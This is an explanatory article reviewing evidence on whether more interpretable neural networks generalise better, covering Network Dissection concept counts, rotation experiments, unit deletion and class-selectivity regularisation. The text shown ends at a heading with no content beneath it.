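# Do more interpretable neural networks perform better? The evidence on interpretability and generalisation

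## What is compared: interpretability scores and generalisation

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure runs the function on examples and repeatedly changes the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Developers design this procedure, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability research tries to explain these mechanisms, and some of it scores how well people can understand a network or part of one. Researchers have used these scores to test whether networks that people understand better also do better on new data. Some studies find that they do, some find the reverse, and some find no relation. The findings depend heavily on what each study measures, because "understandable"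 and "better on new data" each cover several different quantities.

A network computes in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the layer before into a new list. In an image classifier, the first list holds the colours of the pixels and the last holds one number per class ("dog", "kitchen"). The class with the highest number is the network's answer. The list a layer computes for a given input is its representation of that input, and each entry is the output of one unit, or neuron. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, "unit" usually means a channel, which is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the whole picture. Its output is a grid showing where the pattern occurs.

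Early interpretability work looked for meaning in single units. Many units turned out to be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions in a representation that stand for one property of the input. A feature for fur might be a particular mixture of forty units, none of which tracks fur by itself. A layer may hold more features than it has units, provided that few are active at once. Sparse autoencoders, which rest on this idea, are small auxiliary networks that re-express a representation as a few active features from a large dictionary. A network whose units are hard to interpret can therefore still have fairly interpretable features.

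### Accuracy, gap and unfamiliar inputs

Generalisation is how well a trained network performs on data it was not trained on. The simplest measure is test accuracy, the share of held-out examples the network gets right, where those examples are of the same kind as the training data.

A second measure is the generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, define it as the error rate over the whole population of data minus the error rate on the training set. In practice a test set stands in for the population, so the gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. In *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of a network that plays the procedurally generated video game CoinRun, one network trained on 100 levels completed 99.96% of those levels but 61.81% of unseen ones, a gap of 38 points. With 100,000 training levels, the figures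 were 99.57% and 99.25%.

In that game a smaller gap went with higher accuracy, but this is not always so. A network that scores 72% in training and 70% in testing has a smaller gap than one that scores 99% and 90%, but it is less accurate. *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search* (2021) found that, among the network designs in its automated search, those with higher "introspectability" (the paper's interpretability score) had lower accuracy but also a smaller generalisation error. This result could be reported as evidence for or against interpretability, depending on which of the two measures is used.

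A third measure is performance on inputs of a different kind from the training data. A network may have learnt accidental patterns in its training set, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the drop in performance on unfamiliar inputs to such artefacts. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A unit that detects fingers would be easy to name and would help on test photographs from the same source, but not on photographs of fish in the sea. So a network can have a readable unit and good test accuracy but still perform badly on unfamiliar inputs.

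### Kinds of interpretability score

Interpretability has no agreed definition on which to base a measure. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found the term underspecified and the motives for seeking it sometimes in conflict. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, define it as the ability to provide explanations in understandable terms to a human. They accept that Linux source code counts as interpretable under this definition, even though it may be overwhelming to read. The scores in use fall into roughly five kinds.

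- Match with human-labelled concepts. People mark where things such as lamps or grass appear in a set of images, and a program looks for the label that best fits the region where a unit is active. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined size. Two regions of 100 pixels that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33.
- Human prediction tests. A person studies example images that activate a unit and then has to predict which new images will activate it. Because such tests are slow, the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) estimates their outcome automatically.
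- Heatmap quality. An attribution map, or heatmap, shows which parts of an input most affected the output. The score measures, for instance, how well the highlighted parts agree with the parts that ought to matter.
- Accuracy kept after translation into concepts. Researchers replace a network's representation with a sparse list of concepts and see how much accuracy survives. The Inherent Interpretability Score (IIS) sums this over several levels of sparsity.
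- Structural properties that supposedly make a network easier to follow, such as having few active units or computing in a tree-like way. Class selectivity, a number from 0 to 1 for how much more strongly a unit responds to its favourite class than to the others, belongs here too.

Only the human prediction tests always involve a person. The other scores are proxies for interpretability, and a proxy can fail without anyone noticing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe an experiment in which many heatmap methods produced nearly the same pictures before and after the experimenters randomised all the network's weights, so the pictures cannot have depended much on what the network had learnt. They add that many studies never run controlled experiments with human subjects. Sharkey and colleagues warn that sparsity is not a good proxy for interpretability,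 especially when researchers optimise hard for it.

Some measures use interpretability tools without measuring how interpretable a network is. *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a heatmap technique to compute how much each channel contributes to a prediction, then measures how far a test image's contributions are from the training average for its class. This distance correlates with the generalisation gap, with coefficients mostly above 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. That is a strong result about the stability of a network's internal workings, but people could still be unable to interpret a stable network.

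### Two opposed expectations

Many people expect that a model must lose some accuracy to be understandable. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha's overview of a US defence research programme, describes an "inherent tension" between the two, in which deep learning is the most accurate and least explainable method, while decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) are the least accurate and most explainable. They illustrate this with a graph they call notional, meaning that it does not plot measurements. The graph also compares different types of model, so it does not show whether a more readable neural network performs better or worse than a less readable one.

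The opposite expectation is that a network which has found the real regularities in its data should be both more accurate and easier to read, because people know those regularities too. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah holds a version of this view, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a second-hand account written after long exchanges with Olah. In his version, very simple models are readable, somewhat bigger ones are messy because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and stronger ones have crisper concepts again, up to about human-level performance. Beyond that, the concepts may stay crisp but become alien. Olah's evidence comes from image models, and another researcher, Neel Nanda, doubts that it carries over to text. In an exchange quoted in *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Nanda observes that one-layer language models are easier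 to interpret than large ones.

*Understanding RL Vision* proposes a reason why more interpretable networks might generalise better. It suggests that features are readable only if they are general, and that a network forms general features only if its training data vary so much that memorising works poorly. When the researchers trained on only 100 levels of the game CoinRun, they could no longer make much sense of the network's features, but they call their hypothesis "highly unproven". Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, report that a method for finding the smallest structure sufficient for a task made networks more interpretable and cut error by up to 30% on real datasets.

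Each expectation can be right in some cases. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats interpretability as a constraint on what a model may learn and shows how each possible relationship with accuracy can arise. The constraint lowers accuracy if it rules out the best available function, but it can raise accuracy if it mainly rules out functions that memorise the training set, especially when data are scarce.

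### Correlation coefficients

Most of the evidence takes the form of a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Pearson's coefficient, r, uses the values themselves. For each network, take its distance from the average accuracy and its distance from the average interpretability score, and multiply the two. Add up these products and divide by a term that brings the result into the range from −1 to 1:

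r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Pearson's r measures how well a straight line fits the data. One or two outliers can shift it severely, and *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical statistics paper, shows a curve that always rises but has an r of only 0.78. Spearman's coefficient avoids this by replacing the values with their ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of network pairs that agree, meaning the network with the higher accuracy also has the higher score, minus the share that disagree. If τ is 0.60, for example, 80% of pairs agree and 20% disagree (Miot, 2018, *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies*). Values of τ usually lie closer to zero than Spearman's on the same data, so a τ of 0.4 in one study and a Spearman coefficient of 0.5 in another may describe much the same relationship.

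The size of a correlation matters as well as its sign. The square of Pearson's r is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with the other, so r = 0.3 leaves 91% unaccounted for. With thousands of units, even a correlation this weak will have a tiny p-value, which shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation.

### The level of comparison

A correlation also has to run over something, and studies of interpretability use four levels.

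At the lowest level, studies compare units within one network. A unit has no test accuracy of its own, so researchers use a substitute. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) uses the whole network's accuracy on inputs that activate the unit; other studies silence the unit and record the loss. Both measures describe the units' roles inside that network, and do not show that a network with more units of the favoured kind would perform better.

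Comparing different networks is closer to what most people want to know, but the networks tend to differ in design, size and training data all at once. Repeated training runs of one design hold those things fixed and differ only in their random starting weights. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) trained 100 repetitions of each of its best configurations and found at most a mild correlation between accuracy and the quality of the explanations. But repeated runs often end up with almost the same accuracy. Where every run was perfect, the study recorded the correlation as 0 because accuracy did not vary.

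Finally, the points can be moments in a single training run. Many other quantities rise along with accuracy during training, so a correlation at this level is easy to find.

A result at one level may not hold at another. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives an example: people who answer faster than others also tend to be more accurate, yet each person makes more mistakes when hurrying. Simpson's paradox is this kind of reversal between a whole population and the groups within it.

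This could easily happen with networks. Suppose there are two families of networks, A and B, with two members each.

| Network (invented) | Test accuracy (%) | Interpretability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 70 | 0.90 |
| A2 | 75 | 0.92 |
| B1 | 80 | 0.80 |
| B2 | 85 | 0.82 |

Within each family the more accurate network is also the more interpretable one, so the correlation is positive. (With two points it is bound to be exactly 1 or −1, so real studies need more.) Across all four networks, the average accuracy is 77.5 and the average score is 0.86. The products of each network's distances from these averages are −0.30, −0.15, −0.15 and −0.30, which add up to −0.90, and dividing by about 1.14 gives r ≈ −0.79. Spearman's coefficient is −0.6. Kendall's is −0.33, because two of the six pairs agree and four disagree. A researcher who studied family A would report that interpretability and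 accuracy go together, while one who compared all four networks would report a trade-off. Both calculations are correct, but family B is more accurate and less interpretable overall than family A, and that difference outweighs the trend within each family.

### From correlation to cause

Some difference between families A and B, perhaps depth, could cause both B's higher accuracy and its lower score, without either affecting the other. Jiang and colleagues met this problem when they trained more than 10,000 image networks to see which of some 40 measures of network complexity predict the generalisation gap. They addressed it by computing Kendall's τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one training setting, then averaging the results. They illustrate the effect with an imaginary measure that tracks depth perfectly and is otherwise random. Its τ would be 0.362 across all their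 networks, which looks respectable, but the average within groups would be 0.11.

Grouping removes only the common causes that researchers have thought to hold fixed. To learn whether interpretability itself helps or harms performance, they have to change it and measure the effect. One way is to silence a readable unit in a finished network, but Leavitt and Morcos point out that the rest of the network developed with that unit present, so researchers cannot tell from the damage whether the network needed to form such a unit. A better test is to add a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises interpretability, then compare the resulting networks.

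Even this test can mislead. Jiang and colleagues note that an added term can make training harder, so that accuracy falls for reasons unrelated to the property. The term can also have no effect because ordinary training was already encouraging the same property. Finally, the term acts on the score, which may not match what people can understand. For example, Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to train for interpretable activations have allowed features to overlap again, and have also reduced performance.

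## Counting concept detectors in image classifiers

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored image classifiers by counting the units that detect something people have a word for, such as a lamp or a dog. They found that a network can lose most of these detectors with no drop in accuracy. But among networks that had not been altered after training, those with more detectors tended to do better on new tasks.

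### How the count works

Bau and colleagues got their labelled images by merging five datasets into one called Broden (for "broadly and densely labelled"). Its labels cover 1,197 concepts, each of which is a colour, texture, material, part, object or scene. Most labels apply to single pixels, while texture and scene labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "black", "leg" and "cat".

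A program then scores each unit in a layer:

1. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's output at every position.
2. It finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these outputs exceed.
3. It enlarges the unit's grid of outputs to the size of the image and marks the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
4. It computes the IoU between the mask and the labelled region for every concept.
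5. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

The layer's score is the number of different concepts it has detectors for, which Bau and colleagues call the number of unique detectors. A layer with ten dog detectors and no others scores 1.

For unit k and concept c, with mask M and labelled region L in each image x, the formula is:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

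The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same category as c. Suppose there are only three such images and the concept is "lamp":

| Image (invented) | Pixels in mask | Lamp pixels | Overlap | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 500 | 200 | 600 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 900 | 250 | 1,150 |

The IoU is 250/1,150, or about 0.22. The third image has no lamp, so the unit's response there adds to the union and lowers the score.

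An IoU of 0.22 is high for this method. On their project page, Bau and colleagues give the example of a train detector in a much larger network, with an IoU of 0.293. The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share just under 8% of their area. But a strict cut-off would wrongly exclude some units that detect large things. If a concept fills 10% of the images and the mask only 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05, even when the whole mask lies inside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the networks' ranking.

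The 0.5% threshold affects which labels the units get. In a longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried looser thresholds and found that more units matched general concepts such as colours. For example, a unit that responds most strongly to horses and another that responds most strongly to paintings were both labelled as brown detectors.

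Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement, using AlexNet, an early and fairly small image classifier. In its last convolutional layer, conv5, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for these units, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The labels are therefore most trustworthy in the last convolutional layer, where the two papers make most of their comparisons. The check did not test whether people understand a network better when it has more unique detectors.

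### Rotating a layer

At each position in an image, conv5 produces 256 numbers, one per unit. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space whose axes are the units. Rotating the axes gives 256 new ones, each a mixture of the old ones, and loses no information.

The effect appears with two units, a lamp detector with output L and a bed detector with output B. Rotating the outputs by 45 degrees replaces them with (L + B)/√2 and (B − L)/√2. The first rises for both lamps and beds, while the second rises for beds and falls for lamps, so neither responds to only one kind of object. But subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 recovers L exactly.

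Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205, which contains 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. The smaller the rotation, the fewer detectors it removed. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on 365 kinds of scene (Places365) and the other on 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet). Both lost many of their detectors. Earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures of units were as meaningful as the units themselves. If that were so, rotation should have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many.

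The rotation need not change accuracy. The network is g(f(x)), where f computes conv5 and g computes the rest. The rotated layer is r = Qf(x), and the transpose Qᵀ reverses the rotation, so replacing g with g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) gives the original output for every image. The rotated network therefore has the same test accuracy, generalisation gap and performance on unfamiliar inputs, with a fifth of the unique detectors.

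Because g′ begins by undoing the rotation, it doesn't show whether ordinary training would work on a rotated layer. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested this with an AlexNet that classified 50.3% of Places365 images correctly. They froze its lower part, then reset and retrained its top three layers. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the unrotated representation and 51.7% with a randomly rotated one.

So accuracy does not require unique detectors. A network can also have unique detectors without being accurate. The count for conv5 depends only on conv5 and the layers below it, so giving the layers above it random weights would keep every detector but reduce the network's accuracy to chance.

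The rotated AlexNet does not settle whether interpretability and performance are correlated in networks as people ordinarily train them, because researchers built it by hand. Similarly, a good textbook put into cipher, with the key attached, is unreadable but contains the same information. Its existence is not evidence about whether good textbooks tend to be clearly written.

The axes that networks learn do not seem to be random. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared networks trained from different random starting weights and found that their units matched each other better than rotated versions did. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, offer an explanation. Many networks apply a function called ReLU to each unit separately, replacing negative outputs with zero. A later layer can compensate exactly for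 reordering the units before this step or multiplying them by positive numbers, but not for rotating them. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated the layers of a small classifier before the ReLU, one after another, retraining the layers above each time. Accuracy fell about as far as if the rotated layers had never been trained. Zhou and colleagues could rotate without loss because they did so after the ReLU, just before a layer that could reverse the rotation.

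Godfrey and colleagues also repeated the original experiment on newer networks. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, rotation again reduced the share of units that were detectors. They then trained a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block of layers, and rotation no longer changed the share. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks that ReLU, rotation increased it. Before rotation, both networks had far fewer detectors than the standard ResNet-50, although the modified ResNet-50 still reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet. So whether single units are especially readable depends partly on a design choice that has little to do with how well the network classifies.

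### Detectors and accuracy in trained networks

Most of the evidence on ordinary networks comes from comparing the last convolutional layers of different designs. Zhou and colleagues found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They attribute the order mainly to depth, which has also tended to raise accuracy, but deeper networks often have wider layers too. Zhou, Bau and Torralba give counts for object detectors alone in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*. The last column of the table divides their unique counts by the number of units in the layer.

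| Network and training data | Units in layer | Object-detector units | Unique objects | Unique objects per 100 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 | 8.2 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 | 3.7 |
| AlexNet, Places | 256 | 81 | 40 | 15.6 |
| ResNet, Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 | 4.1 |

ResNet detects more kinds of object than AlexNet, but fewer per unit. When Zhou and colleagues divided the count of all unique detectors by the number of units, VGG ranked first. They prefer the undivided count because it better reflects the range of concepts a network covers, but acknowledge that it may favour large networks. The choice of count matters a great deal when judging whether accurate networks are more readable, because someone examining a ResNet will find more concepts in total than in AlexNet but will have eight times as many units to look through.

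The training task also affects the number and type of detectors. Networks trained on scenes have more unique detectors than networks trained on objects, probably because recognising a kitchen involves recognising ovens and sinks. Zhou and colleagues also examined 12 networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, since it never received colour as input.

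Changing one network at a time gives a cleaner comparison. Bau and colleagues trained variants of AlexNet on Places205, and both papers report wider versions trained on Places365.

| AlexNet variant | Accuracy | Effect on detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three repeats with new starting weights | about 50.0% each | similar numbers |
| Without dropout | 49.2% | fewer object detectors, more texture detectors |
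| With batch normalisation | 50.5% | far fewer |
| Last convolutional layer widened from 256 to 768 units | about 0.5 points below standard | many more |
| Earlier layers widened as well | about 0.5 points above standard | many more |

Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Leaving it out lowered accuracy slightly and left the network with fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's outputs to a standard range during training. It raised accuracy slightly but removed many detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes while training, with an effect like that of their random rotation, but they did not test this. It also cannot fully explain the loss, because ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalisation and have the highest numbers of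 unique detectors.

The wider layers had many more detectors, with almost no change in accuracy. Widening them further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. These networks also differed from the standard AlexNet in how they computed an answer from the last convolutional layer, so width may not be the only cause. All the accuracy differences in the table are below one percentage point, so they are weak evidence that more detectors either help or hurt accuracy, but they do show that the number of detectors can change a lot while accuracy barely changes.

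Accuracy and the number of detectors can also diverge during training. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on scenes and retrained it on ImageNet objects, it ended up about as accurate as a network trained on ImageNet from the start, while its number of unique object detectors slowly decreased. Retraining an ImageNet network on scenes first reduced the number and then increased it. The number of detectors seems to depend on what the current task requires.

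The main evidence for a positive relationship comes from applying trained networks to new tasks. Bau and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the outputs of each network's last convolutional layer to recognise human actions in photographs. Networks with more unique object detectors generally gave higher test accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found the same on three more datasets, two of scenes and one of objects.

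Neither paper gives a correlation coefficient, and both note that the networks form two clusters. Networks trained with human labels have more object detectors and higher accuracy than those trained without them. A correlation across both clusters need not hold within either. Human labels could easily cause both differences, since they train a network to recognise things that people name, and the new tasks also require recognising such things.

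The best network for recognising actions was a ResNet trained on ImageNet, even though the same design trained on Places365 had more unique object detectors. Networks trained on Places generally did better on new scene datasets, and networks trained on ImageNet did better on new object datasets. Both papers conclude that accuracy on a new task depends partly on how many concepts a network has and partly on whether those concepts suit the task.

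A more direct test would change the training method to produce more detectors and see whether performance improves. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) comes close to this with a training method that makes a network's channels less redundant. The resulting networks had more unique detectors in every layer than a plain ResNet-34, and they did better at finding similar images, filling in missing parts of images and generating new ones. But less redundant channels will tend to cover more concepts even if no single channel becomes easier to read, so the gain in performance may come from the reduced redundancy.

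### What the count misses

A unit can only match a concept that is in Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room, a concept people would recognise but Broden does not label. A unit for the legs of wooden stools would also score badly, because it covers too little of any labelled chair. In both cases the method treats a readable unit as uninterpretable. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) shows examples from EfficientNet, another image classifier, in which directions that seem to detect a single concept all have an IoU below 0.04. This is a problem for any comparison with accuracy, because if better networks form finer or less familiar concepts, their scores will fall even though their units may be just as clear.

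The method can also overcount detectors. Each unit receives only its best label, so a polysemantic unit counts as a detector if one of the things it responds to matches a concept well enough. Zhou and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids, and the project page lists it as an aeroplane detector with an IoU of 0.144.

Scoring single units also leaves out features that are mixtures of units. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) looked for better axes in the last layers of trained networks and found sets of directions that were more interpretable than its baseline. (The logical formulas in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* deal with a different gap, units that respond to a combination of concepts.)

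The labels also depend on which images the program uses. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeated Network Dissection on resampled sets of images for three networks. The labels were most stable for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and least stable for ConvNeXt. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches and have no convolutional channels, so the method needed an extra step to put each patch's output back in its place in the image. Comparing counts across designs is risky if the labels are more stable in some than in others.

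### Concept counts in CLIP models

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) used Broden to compare 39 newer models, many of them CLIP models, which learn by matching images with their captions. They tested the directions that each model's final classification step uses, rather than computing the IoU of single units. They counted a concept as present if some direction separated images with the concept from images without it, with an average precision of at least 0.9 out of 1.

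Crabbé and colleagues examined whether this count is associated with robustness. They measured robustness by how much of a model's ImageNet accuracy survives on five datasets of unfamiliar images, such as sketches. The robust CLIP models had more concepts than models trained on ImageNet labels, which typically lost over half their accuracy on the unfamiliar images. But some CLIP models trained on a much smaller set of captioned ImageNet photographs had a similarly high number of concepts and were not robust. Another model, trained on the same photographs with image tags added to the captions, had barely more concepts than a network trained on labels. The researchers conclude that the count depends more on the text used in training than on robustness.

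The models with many concepts were also hard to interpret. Each direction in a CLIP model encoded between 3 and 16 Broden concepts on average, depending on the model, and more than 10 in most models. A model can therefore have a large total because its directions each mix many unrelated concepts, in which case more concepts make it less interpretable.

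## Raising and lowering class selectivity during training

A unit that people can easily name may still contribute little to a network's answers. One way to test this is to delete the unit, by fixing its output at zero, and measure how much worse the network performs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that deleting units strongly tuned to one class hurt performance no more than deleting other units, and sometimes less. Deletion has serious limits as a test, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, instead changed how selective units became during training. Networks trained to be less class-selective than usual performed about as well or better, while those trained to be more selective performed worse.

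### Reliance on single directions

Morcos and colleagues first asked whether networks that generalise well depend less on any small group of units. They expected this because memorising examples should use more of a network's capacity than learning a pattern, so random damage to a network that memorises is more likely to hit units it relies on.

To force networks to memorise, the researchers shuffled some of the training labels, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". They then deleted more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training set, because shuffled labels contain no pattern that could generalise. They tested a small network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. In all three, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy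 faster than those trained on the correct labels. Deleting units tests only the directions that coincide with single units, so the researchers also added random noise to every unit in the two smaller networks, which disturbs mixtures of units as well, and the memorising networks again lost more accuracy.

The pattern also held for networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, the five that generalised best withstood deletion better than the five that generalised worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the Spearman correlation between robustness to deletion and test accuracy was 0.914. This correlation is very strong, but reliance on single directions does not measure interpretability. A network could be robust because several of its units each clearly detect dogs, or because it spreads information across units that nobody can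 interpret.

To connect reliance with interpretability, Morcos and colleagues computed a class selectivity index for each unit:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average output for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average output for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.3 on everything else scores (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.5.

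They then deleted units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity index with how much deleting it hurt test performance. The Spearman correlation was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where deleting more selective units tended to do less harm. Almost all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed none. Batch normalisation, which Bau and colleagues had found to remove concept detectors, lowered class selectivity and made networks more robust to deletion. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful.

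### What deletion can miss

Overall accuracy can hide large effects on a few classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, deleted a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

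Deleting a more selective unit did more damage to the worst-affected class but less damage overall. This can happen because a unit selective for beds helps with few of the 365 scene classes, whereas a less selective unit may help a little with many. With so many classes, at least one will always appear badly damaged, so Zhou and colleagues also deleted random mixtures of units for comparison. Deleting these mixtures did less damage to the worst-affected class than deleting single units.

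Another problem is that two units may do the same job. Deleting either one then has no effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the job doesn't matter. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, looked for such duplicates. For each unit, they generated an image designed to activate it strongly and the rest of its layer weakly, then counted how many other units in the layer still responded more strongly. In the early layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, selective units had more of these substitutes, which would explain why deleting them did little harm. But the pattern disappeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet. The count also depends on the scale of each unit's output, which can change without altering what the network computes.

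Deleting many units together partly avoids the problem of duplicate units. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, scored units by how much their behaviour on one class differs from their behaviour on all images, and by how much information their output carries about the class. When they ranked all of a network's units together, neither score reliably identified the important ones. Within a single layer, deleting high-scoring units generally did more harm than deleting random ones. The pooled ranking misleads because low-scoring units are mostly in the first layer and detect general features that later layers need, while units in later layers score higher but are more often duplicates.

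Amjad and colleagues see this as a case of Simpson's paradox that reconciles their results with those of Morcos and colleagues. But it can't fully explain the difference, because Morcos and colleagues also found a negative correlation within individual early layers. The type of network may also matter. Amjad and colleagues used only fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. Their results were also less clear with batch normalisation, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks.

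Whichever way researchers delete units, they still cannot tell whether the network needed to learn selective ones in the first place.

### Changing selectivity in the training objective

Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by adding a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

The classification loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The second term averages the selectivity index over the units in each layer and then over layers, so that wide layers don't dominate. The average excludes the output layer, which has to be class-selective to classify anything. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

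They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They ran each setting 20 times with different random seeds. The table shows the results of lowering selectivity.

| Network | Usual selectivity | Lowered to | Change in test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | up 2.0 points (51.6% to 53.6%) |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
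| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | down about 2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.07 | down 0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | down about 1 point |

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the weakest setting. With a strong reward for selectivity, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce about as much class selectivity as these networks can have without losing accuracy.

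Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two other explanations for the harm. The first was that rewarding selectivity hurt accuracy by leaving some ResNet20 units permanently inactive, but accuracy still collapsed when the researchers changed the units to prevent this. The second was that most units had become selective by ignoring nearly all images, but ResNet20's accuracy had already fallen by 5 points at a setting where most units still responded to over 80% of images.

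Jiang and colleagues noted that terms added to the loss can make training harder, and this problem is more difficult to rule out. Over a moderate range of penalties and rewards, ResNet18 took up to 51 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach 95% of its best accuracy, compared with 35 normally. Slower training could account for some of the harm from raising selectivity. It would not explain why lowering selectivity helped ResNet18, although ResNet18 was the only one of the three networks that improved.

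A network might also satisfy the penalty by rotating its representation, so that selectivity moves from single units into mixtures of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways in both ResNets. They first compared representations using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotation. If the penalty had only rotated the representations, the penalised networks should have resembled ordinary networks as closely as they resembled each other. They resembled ordinary networks less closely, except at the weakest penalty in ResNet18.

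That result shows that the representations had changed, but not that they had lost selectivity. To test this more directly, the researchers searched each layer for the rotation that gave the highest possible selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had not merely shifted selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum barely changed, so mixtures of units there could still be about as class-selective as before.

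Selectivity also seems to matter more in the later layers. Penalising it in only the first three layers still improved ResNet18 and had little or no effect on ResNet20. Penalising it in only the last three improved ResNet18 by less than half a point and made ResNet20 worse.

### When selectivity helps

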